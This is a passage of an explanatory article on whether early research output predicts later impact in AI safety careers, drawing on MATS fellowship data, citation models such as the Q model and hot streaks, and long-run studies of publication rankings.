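# How well early research output predicts later impact in AI safety careers

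## What is being predicted, and how prediction is measured

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through short fellowships. Fellowship organizers, and the laboratories and nonprofits that hire afterwards, must choose among hundreds or thousands of applicants who have published at most two or three papers. They want the people whose work will matter in ten years. How well anyone can pick them depends on how closely early output is linked to later impact. Early output here means whatever a researcher has produced by the time of the selection decision, including papers, citations, code and fellowship projects. Later impact means the contribution they make years afterwards.

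An alignment fellowship is a programme of a few months in which junior people do AI safety research under a mentor. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that runs a large one. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), the main programme is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. Each fellow works on an independent project and meets for at least an hour a week with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety. They fill in a general application, then apply to particular mentors, who may add interviews, coding assessments or a trial piece of work. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and roughly 120 received offers (MATS, 2026).

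Fellows rarely finish a paper in twelve weeks. MATS (2026) asks them for two milestones, usually a research plan and then a poster at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. The available evidence therefore depends on when a decision is made. Those deciding on admission have an application form and some test results, those deciding on extensions have a plan, a poster and a mentor's endorsement, and only an employer a year later is likely to have a paper to read.

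### Forecast, cause and target

Suppose a fellowship notices that alumni who published within a year of finishing have since done better than those who did not. Its staff might use early papers to decide whom to support. They might also conclude that publishing early is good for people, and push every fellow to publish quickly. Applicants would soon hear that early papers count, and would write more of them. Each step needs its own evidence, but people who argue about early publications often move from one to the next without it.

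Using early papers to choose people requires only that early output predicts later impact, whatever the reason. Early papers may simply be a sign that people were already able and hard-working, without contributing to their later impact.

Pushing fellows to publish makes sense only if early success causes later success. A first paper might bring its author a grant, better collaborators or the confidence to stay in the field, so that one of two equally able people would do better later because of a lucky reviewer. Statisticians separate prediction from causal inference, and *Reflection on modern methods* calls models for the two "fundamentally distinct in terms of their purpose and utility". A method that works well for one may work badly for the other. Early success could predict later success well without causing it, and it could also have a real effect that is too small to help anyone choose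 between two applicants.

A measure may stop working once people aim at it. Nearly all the evidence on careers comes from scientists who did not know which of their numbers someone would later study, whereas an applicant to a fellowship in 2026 knows quite well which numbers will be examined.

### Output, impact and what citations leave out

The simplest measure of output is the number of papers a researcher publishes. Researchers who study careers usually weight papers by journal, because a paper in a selective journal tends to take more work. *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 320,564 scientists from 38 countries, weighted each paper by its journal's citation rank, and gave every co-author full credit. Impact is measured by citations. Because some fields cite more than others, many studies divide a paper's citations by the average for similar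 papers of the same age, so a value of 2 means twice the average. The h-index combines output and citations in one number, the largest h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. For example, someone with four papers cited 10, 6, 3 and 1 times has an h-index of 3.

Citation measures such as the h-index barely distinguish between applicants when fellowships are choosing among them. An h-index cannot exceed the number of papers, so applicants with zero to three papers can only score between 0 and 3. Citations also take time to accumulate, so a paper posted three months before the deadline will have few, however good it is.

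Another difficulty in AI safety is that much of the work never becomes a citable paper. When MATS (2024) surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programmes, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears. Alumni have also founded organisations, and one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Such founders add mostly to other people's citation records. Researchers also build tools, such as Petri, a tool for auditing AI models that Anthropic (2026) lists among the work of past fellows in its own programme. Some evaluations stay inside the laboratory that commissioned them, and advice that changes what a company tests before a release, or what a regulator requires, is usually not cited. MATS (2026), announcing a residency for more experienced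 researchers, wrote that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work in forms that are "confidential, unpublished, or outside traditional research roles".

Citations therefore undercount the impact of some groups more than others. A forecast that works well for people who write academic papers may fail for engineers, founders and policy staff, and a study that measures impact by citations cannot detect the failure. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) acknowledges that publication, its own outcome measure, is narrow and does not capture all kinds of impact.

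Fellowships also use mentor evaluations. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) reports that MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. These scores are available within months and cover work that is never published. But each score is one person's opinion of one project, and whether these scores predict anything ten years later is an empirical question.

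### The statistical terms

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Height and weight correlate positively because taller people tend to be heavier, though there are plenty of exceptions. Predictive validity is the correlation between a score at selection and later performance. Persistence is the tendency of researchers to keep their rank among peers, indicated by a high correlation between their ranks at two career stages. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation, so if paper counts at ages 25 and 35 correlated at 0.3, the early count would account for 9% of the variation in the later one.

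A correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance in the outcome, which is little help in judging one applicant but useful for selecting a cohort. If the score and the outcome both follow a bell curve and a programme admits the top tenth by score, about 22% of those admitted will be in the top tenth on the outcome, compared with 10% under a lottery. This is why *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* advises decision makers to focus less on accuracy itself and more on whether decisions improve.

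Scientific impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or papers account for a large share of the total. MATS wrote in its retrospective on winter 2023–24 that it believes the impact of prospective fellows is distributed this way, so that most of the programme's impact comes from a few of its best applicants. If that is right, an average correlation across all applicants is only loosely relevant, because the value of a selection method depends on whether it identifies those few.

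AUC suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who succeeded has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1.0 means the score ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.7 means it ranks 70% of them correctly. AUC does not account for how rare success is. If one applicant in a hundred goes on to found an organisation, even a score with a high AUC can put many non-founders near the top of the list.

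Regression to the mean is the tendency of people picked for an extreme result to come out closer to average the next time, because part of the extreme result was luck. A fellow whose first paper wins a prize will usually write a less celebrated second one, even if their ability and effort haven't declined. In the bell-curve example, the admitted tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean on the score but only about 0.5 above it on the outcome.

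Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers compute it only among people already selected. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professionals play best, because nearly all of them are tall. Studies of fellows have this problem because rejected applicants have no mentor evaluations. In MATS's own data, its screening score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 over the whole pool and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage.

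Survivorship bias arises when a study includes only those who stayed. In the same retrospective, MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted, but noted that anyone for whom the stipend was too low had never joined and so could not answer. In studies of careers, the missing people are those who stopped publishing.

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person, or the same job, without the programme. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. Of these, 24% said alignment research alone, 13% said alignment research with another mentor, and 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment. A paper by someone in that 13% is not wholly due to the programme. For a job, the counterfactual is the next candidate on the list, who might have done it almost as well.

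Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of an award by comparing people just above its threshold with people just below. The people just below are a close substitute for the counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly. If a funder pays for every proposal scoring 70 or more, the applicants at 69 (near misses) and at 71 (narrow wins) probably differ very little except in the money, so a later gap between them is good evidence of the money's effect.

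### When people aim at the measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Part of this effect occurs even when nobody is dishonest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will be less good than their height suggests. This is regression to the mean again, and a selector who knows the strength of the correlation can correct for it.

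*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the sum of the goal and an error. When the error follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. When the error is heavy-tailed, with a heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure. If luck in citations had a heavier tail than real contribution, the most cited junior researchers could therefore be expected to contribute less than those ranked just below them. Contribution is probably heavy-tailed too, so luck would need an even heavier tail, and only data can show whether it does.

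There is some evidence that established measures have already become less informative. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields by h-index and by scientific awards, then compared the rankings. In physics, the rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, but had fallen to 0.00 by 2019. Across the four fields, it fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The decline coincided with growth in author lists, and dividing each paper's citations among its authors brought the correlation back to 0.32. Excluding physicists with enormous collaborations did not eliminate the decline. The study shows that a measure can lose its meaning within a decade because authorship habits change. It does not show that anyone gamed the index, and its sample consisted of eminent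 researchers, not junior ones.

AI is changing those habits much faster. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-assisted writing in the abstracts of about two million preprints and compared authors who adopted it with similar authors who did not. Adopters then posted 36% more manuscripts on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, and 60% more on its social science counterpart. More complex prose was associated with better odds of publication in papers written without AI, but with worse odds in AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, followed the same pattern. The estimate of extra output excludes core AI fields, cannot establish cause, and covers only the period up to June 2024, when the tools were far less capable than they are now.

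By late 2026 the worry had moved from AI-written prose to the research itself. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, observed that in theoretical computer science AI makes it easier to prove theorems as well as to write them up, and asked how a department should judge an author's part in such a paper. Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman as saying that the paper "has come loose from the science". Any study that follows careers for decades relies on papers that took their authors months of work. Two papers on an application form in 2026 may represent far less work, or a different kind of work, so a correlation from the older records does not automatically apply to them.

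### Whose early career

These studies seldom use "early career" as a fellowship would. Kwiek and Szymula count from a scientist's first indexed publication, treating years 5 to 14 as early career and years 15 to 24 as mid-career. Other studies begin at the first large grant, which most fellows are years away from. A typical fellow is in year 0 to 2, and the count has not begun for a fellow without a paper. The definitions fit some fellows better than others, since 28% of the winter 2023–24 fellows at MATS held a doctorate or were working towards one.

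These studies skip the years in which most people leave. By Kwiek and Szymula's figures, about a third of scientists stop publishing academically within four years of starting and about half within ten. But their own sample contains only people who had published for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023, which they acknowledge creates a "success bias". This bias could run in either direction. If strong starters are also more likely to stay, leaving out the dropouts hides some of the predictive value of an early record. If many strong starters leave for industry, leaving them out makes early strength look like a more reliable predictor than it is.

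The time horizons also differ. A ten-year forecast for someone in year 1 ends in year 11, which is still early career by Kwiek and Szymula's definition, so their results mostly concern later years than a fellowship needs to predict. The fellowships' own records are still too short to test a ten-year forecast. MATS has supported researchers only since late 2021, and its oldest alumni finished about five years ago.

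## Models of scientific careers: ability, accumulated advantage and luck

Until fellowships have longer records, anyone forecasting a fellow's career has to rely on evidence from the careers of other scientists. How well that evidence applies depends on why some researchers stay ahead. If researchers differ in lasting ways, early papers reflect qualities that will still affect their work in ten years. If early success brings the money and attention that produce later success, early papers predict well partly because selectors reward them. If success is mostly luck, early papers predict little.

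In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert Merton cites counts from various disciplines in which 5 or 6% of the scientists who publish at all write about half the papers. Citations are even more unequal.

### Ability, advantage and luck

The simplest explanation is that some people are much better at research. Mittermeir and Knorr (1979), in *Scientific productivity and accumulative advantage*, call this the "sacred spark" hypothesis. They accept that scientists differ in ability but question whether the differences are large enough to be the explanation, since a long education ought to make them more alike. One possible reply is that modest advantages multiply, so someone who does each of five steps in a project 30% better than a colleague ends up with a result 3.7 times as good.

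Merton's explanation was cumulative advantage, in which credit brings better facilities for further work, so a small early lead can grow. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. He named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel that promises more to those who already have. Merton's 1988 essay describes two papers that the biologists Lewontin and Hubby wrote together and published back to back, each taking a turn as senior author. Lewontin was already well known to the papers' readers, and the one with him as senior author collected about 525 citations, while the other collected about 310. However, the better-cited paper applied the method that the other one described, so fame may not fully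 explain the difference.

A fellow whose first result was lucky could get the mentor's endorsement and, because of it, the funded extension, while an equally able fellow whose first idea failed would have to leave after twelve weeks.

Luck can also affect a career without any such feedback. A junior researcher may happen to join a project just before its topic becomes fashionable. In a large enough field, some records will look distinguished by chance alone.

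Cumulative advantage seems to predict that scientists who start out together will grow more unequal as they age. Allison and Stewart (1974), in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists*, found strong increases in inequality with career age among chemists, physicists and mathematicians, but their survey compared older and younger scientists at a single point in time. When Mittermeir and Knorr made a similar comparison in six European countries, inequality in publications did not rise steadily with experience, and in biology it fell. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, then examined true cohorts of biochemists and chemists. Inequality grew in the number of papers but not in citations to all of a scientist's previous papers. They also showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not make a cohort more unequal unless people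 accumulate advantage at different rates. Because rising inequality in their model requires both feedback and lasting differences between people, it cannot be used to determine which of the two is responsible.

### The random-impact rule

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked at the order of papers within each career. They reconstructed the records of 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main results come from the 2,887 physicists, about 1%, who had published for at least 20 years, had at least ten papers and never went five years without publishing. They counted the citations each paper received from other papers in the same journals in its first ten years.

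They then asked where in the sequence each physicist's most cited paper fell. It was equally likely to be the first paper, the last, or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

If a researcher writes 50 papers and each is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best is among the first five is 10%, the same as for the last five. If a fellowship applicant has two papers and will write 50 in total, there is a 96% chance that the best is still to come. If the applicant will write only ten in total before leaving research, the chance is 80%.

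The rule concerns the order of a scientist's papers, not their dates. Most physicists in the sample published their top paper in the first 20 years of their careers. To test whether this meant that scientists peak young, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers while keeping the publication dates. The shuffled careers peaked at the same ages as the real ones. Scientists' hits cluster in certain years because they write more papers in those years.

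They also found no change in the citations of other papers before or after the big hit. This counts against a strong version of cumulative advantage, in which one famous paper lifts the citations of everything that follows, but success could still lead scientists to publish more. The yearly output of physicists with the most successful top papers almost tripled over their careers, while that of the least successful rose only modestly, as one would expect if success brought students and grants.

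### The Q model

The timing of a scientist's best paper would also be random if scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. Sinatra and colleagues simulated this case by drawing every paper's citations from one common distribution. The simulation reproduced the random timing, but not how citations to physicists' best papers rise with the number of papers they write. It also didn't reproduce the link between citations to the best paper and citations to the rest. In the real data, high-impact papers come from people whose other papers are also highly cited.

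To fix this, they gave each scientist a constant, Q. In the Q model, a paper's citations are

citations = Q × p

where p is a random draw, made afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. They think of p as the potential of the project that the scientist happens to choose, and of Q as what the scientist makes of it. Someone with a high Q can still write an ignored paper by drawing a low p. A very famous paper usually needs both to be high.

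Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ln(citations) = ln Q + ln p. To estimate Q, one averages the logarithms of a person's citation counts, subtracts the average of ln p (0.92 in this sample), and takes the exponential of the result. For example, a physicist with three papers cited 4, 10 and 30 times has an average logarithm of 2.36. Subtracting 0.92 leaves 1.44, which gives a Q of about 4.2, compared with a typical Q of about 2.5 in the sample. Because the method averages logarithms, one very highly cited paper barely changes the Q of someone with a long record.

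Q and p are both roughly log-normal, so most values are modest and a few are very large. The fitted variance is 0.21 for ln Q and 0.93 for ln p. A physicist one standard deviation above average in ln Q gets about 1.6 times the typical number of citations, while a paper one standard deviation above average in ln p, the luck term, gets about 2.6 times. Differences between physicists therefore account for only 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in ln(citations).

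These variances also show where the heavy tail in scientific impact comes from. If citations follow the fitted distribution, the top tenth of papers collect about 42% of all citations. Expected citations are less concentrated among people. If every physicist wrote the same number of papers, the top tenth by Q would expect about 20% of the citations. Physicists also differ in output, and those with a higher Q tend to write somewhat more, so the top tenth by expected total would get about a third. Because much of the concentration comes from lucky papers, MATS's belief that a few fellows produce most of the impact could be true of a cohort in hindsight even if nobody could have named those fellows in advance.

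The model explains how the timing of a scientist's best paper can be random while their general level is predictable. Each paper's impact is a random draw from a distribution shared by all scientists, multiplied by the scientist's Q. Any of a scientist's papers is equally likely to be the best, so nobody can say when it will appear, but its likely impact depends on Q and on the number of papers. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a physicist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for the best to reach about 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 and as many papers can expect a best paper with about 250. Doubling output would add only about seven citations to the low-Q physicist's best paper, but more than 50 to the high-Q physicist's.

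Q can help with forecasting only if it stays the same over time. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. But the first half of each career contained at least 25 papers.

### How many papers it takes to estimate Q

One or two papers give one or two draws of p, and p varies much more than Q does. Averaging over n papers divides the variance of the luck by n. The reliability of the estimate, meaning the share of the differences between people's averages that reflects real differences in Q, is

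reliability = var(ln Q) / (var(ln Q) + var(ln p)/n)

The formula is standard in test theory, where n is the number of questions in an exam. In the table below, the first column of results uses the physicists' variances. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) refitted the model to 20,040 scientists from many disciplines and got variances of 0.56 for ln Q and 1.67 for ln p, which the second column uses. The last column, again for the physicists, gives the chance that, of two people with n papers each, the one with the better average has the higher Q.

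| Papers (n) | Reliability, physicists | Reliability, many disciplines | Chance of ranking two physicists correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 86% |

If two applicants have one paper each, picking the one with more citations is right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If an applicant's only paper has ten times the typical number of citations, the best guess is that their next one will get about 1.5 times the typical number. A physicist with three papers and an apparent Q of 4.2 most likely has a true Q of about 3.1, because some of the high average is probably luck.

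Sinatra and colleagues were more optimistic. Williams (2016) reported their view that as few as ten papers determine Q in *Predicting Scientific Success*, a news article published on the same day as the study. By the formula, ten papers give a reliability of 0.69, which is good enough to sort a large group roughly but less useful for judging one person, because the typical error in ln Q is still about two-thirds as large as the typical difference between physicists. In the paper itself, Sinatra and colleagues write that the error in Q drops below 10% after 20 papers. Their variances imply a standard error of about 22% at that point and would require more than 90 papers to reach 10%, so they may be measuring error in some other way.

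Their test of actual forecasts also suggests some overconfidence. They estimated Q from each physicist's first 20 papers and predicted the h-index at 40 papers. The true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of the physicists, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the errors followed a bell curve and the model's uncertainty estimates were correct.

The variance of ln Q is also somewhat uncertain. The fitted matrix in the paper gives 0.21, but one figure caption gives 0.46. The caption's figure is probably the standard deviation, since 0.46 is the square root of 0.21. If it were the variance, the reliability of a single paper would be 0.33, which is still low.

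Even so, a single paper helps in choosing a cohort. Under the physicists' variances, if a selector picked the top tenth of a large pool using one paper per candidate, the average Q of those chosen would be 39% above the pool's. With three papers per candidate it would be 61% above, and with perfect knowledge of Q about 105% above. One paper therefore gives more than a third of the gain from knowing Q perfectly.

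A real fellowship would do worse than this, because the calculation uses ten years of citations and a selector has perhaps a few months of them. The success of a fellow's only paper may also be mostly due to the mentor who chose the question. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any single collaborator made little difference to Q, but they studied long careers with many collaborators.

However, the study's sample has a restricted range. The 2,887 physicists had all survived decades of selection, and the study acknowledges that its data lack young scientists who left early. Fellowship applicants probably vary more, and if so, one paper is somewhat more informative about them.

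### Hot streaks

The Q model treats a person's level as constant and each paper as an independent draw. Liu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2018) found that the draws are not independent. They collected auction prices of works by 3,480 artists, online ratings of films by 6,233 directors, and ten-year citation counts of papers by 20,040 scientists. Each person's best, second-best and third-best works each fell at a random point in the career, consistent with the random-impact rule, but they fell close to each other. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance.

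They explained this with a small change to the model. A person works at a baseline level, rises to a higher level for a while, which they call a hot streak, and then falls back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and 68% of those had only one. A streak most often lasted around 3.7 years and typically took up a fifth of the career. It was equally likely to begin at any point in the sequence of papers, which is why the best paper still appears at a random position. People wrote no more papers than usual during a streak, and those with a higher baseline also reached a higher peak.

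Later work has largely confirmed the clustering. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) replicated it for the five most cited papers in each career. *Team careers in science* (2024) found that a lasting group of collaborators can produce its best paper at almost any point in its history, and that its top papers also cluster. Some people have more than one streak. Nobel laureates averaged 1.71 streaks before the prize, according to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020).

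Nobody has found a reliable way to tell when a streak will start. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) tested several possible triggers, including a new research topic, a new employer, a new grant and a move into a field that was about to become popular. None explained the start of streaks on its own, and changes of employer were less common at the start of a streak than expected by chance.

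Hot streaks make short records even less informative than the table suggests. The reliability formula treats three papers as independent draws. If a junior researcher writes all three within 18 months, they may all fall inside one streak or all fall outside one, and so reflect that period more than the researcher's usual level. Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring streaks leads evaluators to underrate people whose streak is still to come and overrate people who had one early, whose impact may peak early and then fade unless a second streak arrives.

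### What Q stands for

Q could reflect any lasting difference between scientists, not only talent, because the model requires only that some people's papers consistently receive more citations than others'. Sinatra and colleagues say that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a person's education, institution, gender or field. If a first job at a famous laboratory multiplied the citations of every later paper by the same factor, that increase would be part of Q, although Merton would call it an advantage. A stable Q is therefore compatible with cumulative advantage that acts very early and then levels off.

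*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether any personal quality is needed to explain citation records. It starts from the observation that authors copy most references, about 80% by one estimate, from the reference lists of other papers. In models built on this habit, citations lead to more citations whatever the merit of the work. The paper acknowledges that the original copying model cannot explain why some scientists have one highly cited paper after another, but argues that an upgraded version can. Such a model shows that citation records do not prove talent. A selector could still use early citations to forecast later ones, but would not know whether they reflect good research.

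*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the Q model outside academic science. Software is the closest match to what many alignment fellows do. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied people who publish software packages on GitHub. They treated a person's contribution to one project as a single work and measured its impact by how many other packages came to depend on that project, directly or through one intermediary. They fixed the analysis plan in advance, ran the full analysis on half of the contributors, and then repeated it on the other half. Each half had about 14,000 usable careers.

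The biggest hit was again almost equally likely to be any of a person's works, though slightly more likely to be an early one. A stable personal factor accounted for about 25% of the variance in a work's impact, close to the 18% and 25% that the two sets of Q-model variances imply for papers. Longer records revealed this factor more reliably. When Ibrahim and Zaki split each career into two random halves, the correlation between a person's average impact in each half was 0.29 among people with three or more works and 0.53 among those with ten or more.

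They also tried to separate the stable factor from momentum, the tendency of one success to lift the next few works and then fade. In their main analysis, the stable factor accounted for only about a fifth of the similarity between one work and the next, and momentum accounted for the rest. But the stable factor's share ranged from 18% to 100% depending on which half of the data they used and how they handled a gap in the records from 2020 to 2022. They decline to call the stable factor skill because it also includes visibility and position on the platform. They advise anyone reading a GitHub profile to look for consistency across many works and give little weight to the size or date of one hit, but few fellowship applicants have enough works for this.

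The random-impact rule does not always hold. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) examined the 11 years around when American academics receive tenure, a permanent post. Within that window, the timing of their most cited paper was not random, although the rule held in the study's comparison samples and in the broader population of scientists. A deadline with a career at stake may well change when people do their best work, or which work they choose to publish. Fellowships set similar deadlines over a much shorter period, but no one has tested the rule on fellows.

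No one has tested it on people who began their careers with today's AI tools, either. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 421 established contributors before and after January 2023, using an earlier group to adjust for ageing. The weight of the stable factor changed by 0.035 more than ageing would explain (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.23), so they could have detected only a large shift. Their data end in September 2025, and everyone in the comparison had a record before 2020, whereas most current fellowship applicants did not.

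## What long-run publication records show

If scientists differ in lasting ways, or if early success keeps leading to later success, those who start ahead should mostly stay ahead. To measure how often they do, Kwiek and Szymula ranked 320,564 scientists by output in early career, mid-career and late career (2019 to 2023). They compared each scientist with others in the same discipline at the same career stage, and divided each ranking into ten equal groups. They used ranks instead of raw counts because scientists publish more now than they did decades ago. Then they took the top tenth at one stage and looked up where the same people had ranked at the stage before.

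### Who reaches the top tenth

The table shows where the mid-career top tenth had ranked in early career.

| Early-career position | All 16 disciplines | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 52.39% | 48.24% |
| Second tenth | 20.94% | 19.61% |
| Third tenth | 10.33% | 10.72% |
| Fourth to seventh tenths | 14.09% | 17.12% |
| Eighth and ninth tenths | 1.73% | 3.79% |
| Bottom tenth | 0.51% | 0.52% |

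Across all disciplines, 83.66% of the 32,063 mid-career top performers had been in the top three tenths early in their careers, and only 162 had been in the bottom tenth. Because every tenth contains the same number of people, the percentages can also be read forwards. Someone in the early top tenth had a 52% chance of being in the mid-career top tenth, compared with an average of about 5% for everyone else. If output followed a bell curve at both stages, a correlation of about 0.76 would produce nearly the same pattern, though moves from the bottom tenth to the top would be even rarer. That correlation is far stronger than the 0.3 in the earlier example of a selection score.

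Even so, a selector who backed only the early top 10% would have missed 48% of future top performers, and about half of those backed would have dropped out of the top 10%. Backing the early top 30% would have found 84% of future top performers, but only 28% of those backed would have become top performers. Computing is the least predictable of the 16 disciplines in this respect. About 10% of its mid-career top performers came from the bottom half of the early ranking, compared with 6% overall.

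The pattern is similar from mid-career to late career, as 53.83% of the late-career top tenth had been in the mid-career top tenth. The bottom of the ranking is less stable. Of the mid-career bottom tenth, 37% had been in the bottom tenth in early career, and 31% of the late-career bottom tenth had been in the bottom tenth in mid-career.

Journalists have made the result sound more final than it is. *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) gives the persistent group as the top half of researchers, when it is the top tenth. The headline refers to jumps from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Rising from the middle is fairly common, as 16% of mid-career top performers had been outside the early top three tenths. Kwiek told the magazine that there is "some mobility, not closure or total immobility", and that publication indicators work much worse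 for individuals than for large numbers of people. A selector would also struggle to spot the rare people who leap from bottom to top, because Kwiek and Szymula found no clear pattern in who they are or how they publish.

They also modelled the odds of reaching the mid-career top tenth, meaning the chance of getting there divided by the chance of not getting there. In computing, having been in the early top tenth multiplied the odds by 14.6 after adjusting for gender, citations per paper, international collaboration and team size. The unadjusted multiple is about 15.3, so those four factors account for almost none of the persistence. Having twice the average citations per paper early on, rather than the average, raised the odds by only 5%. But the whole model had an R² of just 0.18 in computing, the lowest of any discipline. It separates early top performers from the rest very well but is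 little help in predicting which of the other 90% will rise.

### What the rankings leave out

Kwiek and Szymula's sample includes only researchers who kept publishing, but anyone selecting early-career researchers also has to account for those who will stop. If a fifth of the strong starters had stopped publishing before mid-career, 52% of the mid-career top tenth would still have been strong starters, because people who leave can't appear in a later ranking. But a strong starter's chance of reaching that top tenth would be only about 42%.

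The study's outcome measure is also output rather than the impact that matters to a fellowship. In the manuscript version, Kwiek and Szymula write that scholarly impact matters much more in the long term. A paper in a highly cited journal counts for more even if nobody cites it. Every co-author gets full credit, so a scientist who comes to lead a large group is credited with all its papers. Some of the persistence in output may therefore come from scientists keeping jobs as group leaders.

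The main problem with applying these records to a fellowship is that they start in year 5, after a fellowship would have chosen its people. By year 14, many of the remaining scientists have won grants and permanent posts, so their rank in years 5 to 14 partly reflects who won those posts. Ten years of papers also give a much steadier measurement than two. The evidence that top performers keep their rank is weaker over shorter windows. Kwiek and Szymula cite an Italian study that followed 2,883 top performers through three consecutive four-year periods. About 55% kept their top rank for two periods, and 35% kept it for all three.

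A researcher's output can follow almost any path within a decade. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) examines the publication histories of 2,453 computer scientists on the faculties of American and Canadian universities. Only about a fifth of them clearly fit the pattern long described in studies of careers, in which productivity rises quickly to an early peak and then declines slowly. The others peaked late, kept rising, stayed flat or followed some other course. Researchers' ranks can still be stable when papers are added up over ten years, because the totals hide short-term swings. But a selector who sees only one or two years may be seeing such a swing, so a slow first year is weak evidence of how someone's output will develop.

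### Starting from the successful

Another way to study the question is to begin with famous scientists and look back at how they started. Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo (2023), in *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, took the 100 researchers with the highest h-index in each of eight fields, which range from genetics to philosophy of science. They looked for four advantages in the five years after each person's first paper:

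- 47% had worked at one of the world's top 25 universities.
- 77% had published in one of the top five journals in their field.
- 68% had placed most of their papers in the top quarter of journals.
- 27% had written a paper with someone else on the list.

In the abstract, the share with at least one advantage is over 95% "across multiple fields". The share is 92% for all eight fields together and reaches 95% only in genetics, development economics, cognitive psychology and metabolomics.

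A selector needs to know what share of people with an early advantage become prominent. A list of prominent people cannot show this because it leaves out those who had the advantage and did not become prominent. Suppose a field has 10,000 entrants, 100 of whom become prominent, and 77 of those 100 have an early paper in a top journal, as in the study. If 1,000 of all entrants have such a paper, 7.7% of them become prominent, compared with about 0.26% of the other entrants. Those with an early paper are then about 30 times as likely to become prominent, though 92% of them still do not. If 3,000 entrants have one, they are only about 8 times as likely.

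Krauss and colleagues estimated how common the advantages are, but their comparisons are rough. For the top-five-journal figure, they divided the number of papers in the most cited 5% by the number of researchers in the world, or by the number of university staff, and got between 3% and 14%. Papers in the most cited 5% did not necessarily appear in top-five journals. For co-authorship, they compared writing with another member of the top 100 to writing with any senior researcher. They also applied university and journal rankings from 2021 to careers that had begun decades earlier. Some journals may have ranked highly in 2021 because members of the top 100 had published in them.

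The fourth advantage is partly circular. When two people on the list write a highly cited paper together, it raises both of their h-indexes and helps put both of them on the list.

Their forecasts support a weaker claim than their title makes. They split the prominent researchers into quarters by h-index 20 years after the first paper, and trained a model to predict each person's quarter from the four advantages, gender and location. The model identified 38% of the top quarter and 40% of the bottom quarter, compared with 25% for guessing. Knowing a person's h-index quarter at year 5 gave better predictions, partly because a researcher's h-index at year 20 includes the papers and citations from the first five years. However, range restriction makes early advantages look weaker in this sample than they would in a whole field.

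### Famous co-authors

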